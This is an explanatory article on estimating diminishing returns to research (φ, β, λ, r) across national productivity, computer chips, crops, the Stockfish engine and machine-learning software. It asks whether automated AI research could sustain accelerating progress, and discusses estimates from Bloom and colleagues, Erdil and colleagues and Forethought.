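The low r for the other OECD countries probably reflects Herzer's method rather than ideas being harder to find there. He subtracted each year's average across countries from the data to remove influences common to all of them, so he measured how much a country's TFP rises relative to the others when its research effort does. If a Belgian discovery also raises productivity in France, it does little for Belgium's relative position, and r looks small even if research has a large effect worldwide. Herzer instead attributes the low values to greater duplication of research outside the United States.

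### Growth from other countries' ideas

A country behind the technological frontier can adopt methods that others have already discovered, so its productivity growth overstates what its own research yields. The resulting bias in estimates of φ depends on how the contribution from adoption changes over time.

Suppose research effort grows by 6 per cent a year and TFP by a steady 4 per cent. With λ = 1, the formula gives a φ of −0.5. But if domestic research contributed 2 percentage points of TFP growth at first and only 1 point 20 years later, with adoption making up the difference, then the yield of domestic research fell faster than the formula assumes. The correct φ in that case is −1.4.

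The bias can also go the other way. As a country catches up, it has fewer foreign methods left to adopt. If domestic research keeps adding 1 percentage point a year to growth while adoption fades, total growth might fall from 4 to 2 per cent over 20 years. An economist who attributed the whole slowdown to research getting harder would put φ at about −2.3, when the correct value is −1.1. Estimates for economies such as South Korea and Taiwan could contain both errors, in different decades.

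Catching up may also help explain why results vary so much between samples. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* compares the two theories and finds support for φ below one in a panel of OECD countries, but for φ = 1 in a country-level panel and a panel of South African manufacturing. In separate estimates for 25 South African manufacturing sectors, φ is one or higher in 12. South African factories can buy machinery and designs from abroad, so their productivity could keep growing without much domestic research, which could make it look as if research never gets harder. Consistent with this, Neves and Sequeira found lower values of φ in studies that cover only rich countries, which have less technology to adopt from abroad.

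Measuring research effort worldwide instead of nationally can raise or lower the estimate of φ. US research effort rose 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, or 2.4 per cent a year, which gives a φ of −0.6 if TFP grew by 1.5 per cent a year. The number of researchers in all OECD countries rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and about 2015, or 3.6 per cent a year. If American firms draw equally on all of this research, φ falls to −1.4. But in a country where effort grew by 8 per cent a year and TFP by 3 per cent, switching to the OECD total raises φ from −1.7 to −0.2, because national effort grew faster than that total. Firms can use much foreign research but not all of it, so neither measure is quite right, and the right weight on foreign research probably differs between countries.

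## Do computer chips and AI software give different values?

Computer chips and software both give higher values of φ than US productivity growth does. For chips φ is about 0.8, while for corn, soybeans and wheat it is roughly between −3 and −6. Estimates for software mostly fall between the values for chips and for the US economy, but they are much less certain. They are also of little help in judging whether AI research could speed itself up, because the number of AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments grew at the same time.

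### Why chips have a high φ

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, which means that percentage growth per unit of effort fell by 6.8 per cent a year. For the US economy as a whole, it fell more slowly, by 5.1 per cent a year, so it seems odd that chips have the smaller β.

β is this fall divided by the growth of knowledge over the same period. Chip density doubled about every two years, which is growth of 35 per cent a year, so its β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. US productivity grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year, so its β is 5.1/1.5, or 3.4.

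The contrast between chips and the US economy is clearer per doubling than per year. Chip density doubled about 22 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. US productivity has gone through only about one and a half doublings since the 1930s. At that rate, one doubling makes further percentage growth about 11 times as hard.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry kept expanding its research. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies accepted the falling returns because the many uses of chips made demand for better ones grow so fast.

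The estimate for chips is also less sensitive to crowding than the US estimate. Research effort grew only a fifth as fast as chip density, so φ equals 1 − 0.2λ, which is between 0.8 and 1 for any λ between 0 and 1. The returns to research effort, r, are about 5 regardless of λ.

φ stays well above zero even with a far more extreme count of chip research. Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold, mostly because the company was new in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending. Using Intel alone would still give a φ of 0.61 and an r of 2.6.

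Bloom and his co-authors assume that density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year. If growth had gradually slowed to 23 per cent by 2014, or doubling every three years, φ would be about 0.73. As with patents, φ would be lower using a measure that rises more slowly than density, such as the contribution of chips to national productivity.

### Crops

Research on corn seeds grew about as fast as research on chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate that corn seed research rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, or 7.8 per cent a year. But corn yields grew by only about 1.4 per cent a year, and more slowly at the end than at the start.

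The table gives their estimates of β for four crops and the corresponding φ, with λ = 1. The broader count of research also includes work on protecting crops, such as developing herbicides and pesticides.

| Crop | β, seed research only | φ | β, including crop protection | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 7.2 | −6.2 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Soybeans | 6.3 | −5.3 | 3.8 | −2.8 |
| Wheat | 6.8 | −5.8 | 3.7 | −2.7 |
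| Cotton | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.9 | 1.9 |

For corn, soybeans and wheat, φ is strongly negative on either count of research effort, and r is between 0.14 and 0.27. Cotton is the exception because, on the broader count, its yield growth almost tripled while research effort rose only 1.7-fold. Taken literally, cotton's φ of 1.9 would mean that a fixed number of researchers could produce explosive growth.

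More likely, something besides research raised cotton yields. Bloom and his co-authors smooth the data to remove the effects of weather, but yields also depend on what farmers plant and how they grow it. Yields of the four crops only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so each β is estimated from about one doubling, and an unusual decade at either end can change it greatly.

### How to measure progress in software

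For software, A usually stands for efficiency. If a new version of a program needs half as much computing power to get the same result, its efficiency has doubled.

Erdil and colleagues describe two ways to measure software progress in machine learning. Researchers can choose a fixed level of performance, such as a given accuracy in image recognition, and track the computing power needed to reach it. Or they can fit a statistical model that predicts performance from computing power and the date, and attribute to software any improvement that computing power does not explain.

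These methods can give different answers. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used a fixed level of accuracy and found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a statistical model and found that it doubled every 9 months. One possible reason is that some new algorithms help only when computing power is plentiful, and a test with a fixed, modest target doesn't measure those gains. But a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips might not benefit from them either.

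*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes a third approach, measuring language models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete and comparing models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families. Extra computing power has about the same effect in both families, so the paper can estimate the contribution of better algorithms separately. It puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, a doubling time of less than seven months.

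### The Stockfish chess engine

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers publish detailed records of its progress. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted gains in strength into gains in efficiency by asking how much faster a computer would have to be to produce the same improvement. They counted a gain of 99 Elo points, the standard unit of chess ratings, as a doubling of efficiency.

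They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the computer network Stockfish's developers use to test changes. Unlike the US series for researchers and productivity, the number of tests and the program's efficiency did not rise in step, so they could estimate λ and β separately.

| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| φ | 0.524 | 0.066 |
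| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

After efficiency doubles, developers running the same number of tests add 44 per cent more efficiency per year in absolute terms, but 28 per cent less in percentage terms. Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31 per cent.

The simpler method of dividing growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. That method assumes balanced growth, and Stockfish was far from it. With an r of 0.825, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. The fast progress in the data was therefore partly temporary, and dividing the growth rates wrongly attributes it to high returns to research.

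The estimate of 0.825 is below the threshold of one for the simplest feedback loop, but one is within the margin of error. The estimate also depends on the conversion from ratings to efficiency. If doubling computer speed added 70 rating points instead of 99, the same history would give an r of 1.17.

There are two more reasons to treat the estimate with caution. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the estimate would attribute to testing some progress that the ideas made possible. The estimate also measures research effort by the number of tests run on computers, rather than by the hours programmers work. It therefore describes what happens when developers get more computing power for testing, not what would happen if there were more programmers and the same number of test machines.

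### Other programs

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that records as detailed as Stockfish's are rare. For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the available data. The table shows their median estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. φ is calculated as 1 − β.

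| Field | Time for efficiency to double | φ | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 0.02 (−3.05 to 0.78) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | −0.02 (−2.91 to 0.79) | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 0.35 (−1.89 to 0.86) | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.31) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | −0.29 (−3.95 to 0.75) | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

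Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and the figures measure how much experience the program needs. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources.

The intervals for φ include both strong fishing out and strong standing on shoulders, so these data do not show whether φ is positive or negative in any of the four fields. The medians close to zero are weak evidence too, because Erdil and his co-authors assumed a median of one for β before looking at any data. That is the same as a φ of zero, and a single rate of progress could shift the median only slightly.

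The data are more informative about r, whose median is above one in all four fields. But the whole interval is above one only for SAT solvers, and that estimate has a weak basis. Its doubling time comes from a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

For computer vision, the measure of progress used could determine whether r is above or below 1. Dividing growth rates gives an r of 1.45 if the doubling time is 9 months. With the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found, and the same growth in researchers, r would be about 0.82.

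Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for AI algorithms, including those behind language models. Their estimates range from below 1 to above 1. An r of 1 corresponds to a φ of 0 if λ is 1, or 0.5 if λ is 0.5.

They put more weight on the problems with the data than on the estimates. For example, they first measured effort on language models by the number of papers on natural language processing. That count leaves out work in other branches of AI, whose methods language models also use. If this outside work grew faster than the work they counted, their estimate of r is too high.

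### Researchers or computing power?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Companies hired more researchers and bought more chips over the same years, so some of the progress that seems to come from more researchers may have come from more experiments.

Suppose algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient every year, the number of researchers doubles every two years, and computing power for experiments triples every year. These are continuous growth rates of about 125, 35 and 110 per cent a year. The figures for researchers and computing power are only illustrative.

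If progress came only from researchers, r is 125/35, or 3.6. If researchers and computing power contributed equally, effort grew at the average of their two rates, 72.5 per cent, and r is 1.7. With λ = 1, φ is 0.72 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

The effect on a software feedback loop is even larger. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but they do not supply more chips. If computing power accounts for half of effort, 1 per cent more researchers add only half a per cent to effort. This halves the loop's r to 0.86, below the threshold. The same history of progress can therefore suggest a strong explosion or none, depending on the share of effort attributed to computing power.

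Leaving out computing power makes the estimate of φ too high if computing power grew faster than the number of researchers, and too low if it grew more slowly. But if the two rose together, the record of progress alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

### Could more researchers replace experiments?

The example with equal weights also assumes that a given percentage increase in researchers always raises research output by the same percentage, even as computing power per researcher falls. Whether this is true depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Growiec and colleagues estimated the corresponding elasticity for laboratory equipment.

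Suppose again that researchers and computing power start out equally important, and that computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, a hundred times as many researchers would make effective effort about 30 times as large. With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number could at most double it, so the software loop would soon stall, however high φ was.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that researchers and computing power are substitutes in the simpler version of their model, but complements in the version that accounts for how large the leading AI models have become. If they are complements, a shortage of computing power would hold research back.

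The disagreement is about what counts as a useful experiment. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments. But if they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those have also become ten times as large, the company can run no more experiments than before. The data cover only four companies over eleven years, which is too little to show which assumption is right.

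*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that a software explosion is possible despite this problem, because better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A fixed stock of chips could then support more and more experiments as software improved. In the numerical example, effective computing power would grow along with the number of AI researchers, and r for the loop would return to 1.7.

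This works only if experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability while using less compute. Chan and colleagues found that an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

### How likely is acceleration?

A research organisation's note, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. The estimate assumes that AI has fully automated the work of improving AI and that people do nothing to slow it down.

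Forethought starts from the estimates of r for computer vision, chess, SAT solvers and linear programming. It adjusts them upward because research makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run, so a doubling of efficiency understates the gain in research labour. It also adjusts them downward because limited computing power for experiments reduces the effect of that labour. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments give an r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson favour a range of 0.5 to 2.

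The 50 per cent probability is therefore a judgement about a wide range centred near the threshold. The four starting estimates add less support than four estimates normally would, because three of them each rest on a single rate of progress. SAT solvers and linear programming also have little to do with the algorithms that would make AI researchers better.

Forethought is more confident about chips. It starts from an r of 5 and reduces it to 3, assuming that human thought accounts for 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. It lowers the figure to about 4 because returns are likely to fall, and allows for a further reduction because chip technology may be close to physical limits. Forethought gives the chip loop about a 65 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

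The estimate is about 80 per cent for a loop in which robots also build the chip factories. The values of r add when loops work together, so the estimate rises to about 75 per cent for software and chip design combined and about 90 per cent for all three.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and co-authors, September 2026) finds that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to make growth explode. This does not directly contradict Forethought, whose probabilities assume that AI does all of the research. For instance, if β for software is 0.8 and λ is one, growth from the software loop would explode if AI did all of the tasks but fade if it did less than 80 per cent of them.

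For the same reason, experiments with current AI systems may not settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill call for such experiments because the historical data are so poor. A reply, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, agrees about the data but doubts that experiments in the next year or two would help. As long as AI cannot do every part of the research, adding more of it will bring diminishing returns. The experiments would show these diminishing returns whether or not complete automation would later lead to an explosion.

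### Would a high φ last?

Chips are the best evidence that a high φ can last a long time. Chip density doubled 22 times, and the effort required for each doubling rose only slowly. The data cover about 13 doublings for computer vision, about three for linear programming, and only one for crop yields. However, Bloom and his co-authors estimate one average β for the whole period and do not test whether it rose towards the end.

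Chips may also be an unusual case. Moore's law became famous because progress continued for so long, and AI has attracted attention for the same reason. If people study fields because they have recently grown fast, the estimates will tend to be higher than future values. Most other fields have steeper diminishing returns than software, so software may well become more like them as it matures.

New fields are also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is young, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. This faster growth makes φ look lower. A burst of early progress that has not yet settled down also distorts the estimates by making r look higher, as it did for Stockfish.

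Forethought expects returns to fall eventually in every loop, so that acceleration gives way to slower growth and then a plateau. The important question is how much progress happens before then. Suppose β for AI software starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 with each doubling of efficiency, with λ = 1 and enough computing power for experiments. Growth would accelerate for ten doublings, until β reached 1. Software would then be about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and its percentage growth rate would be almost six times as high.
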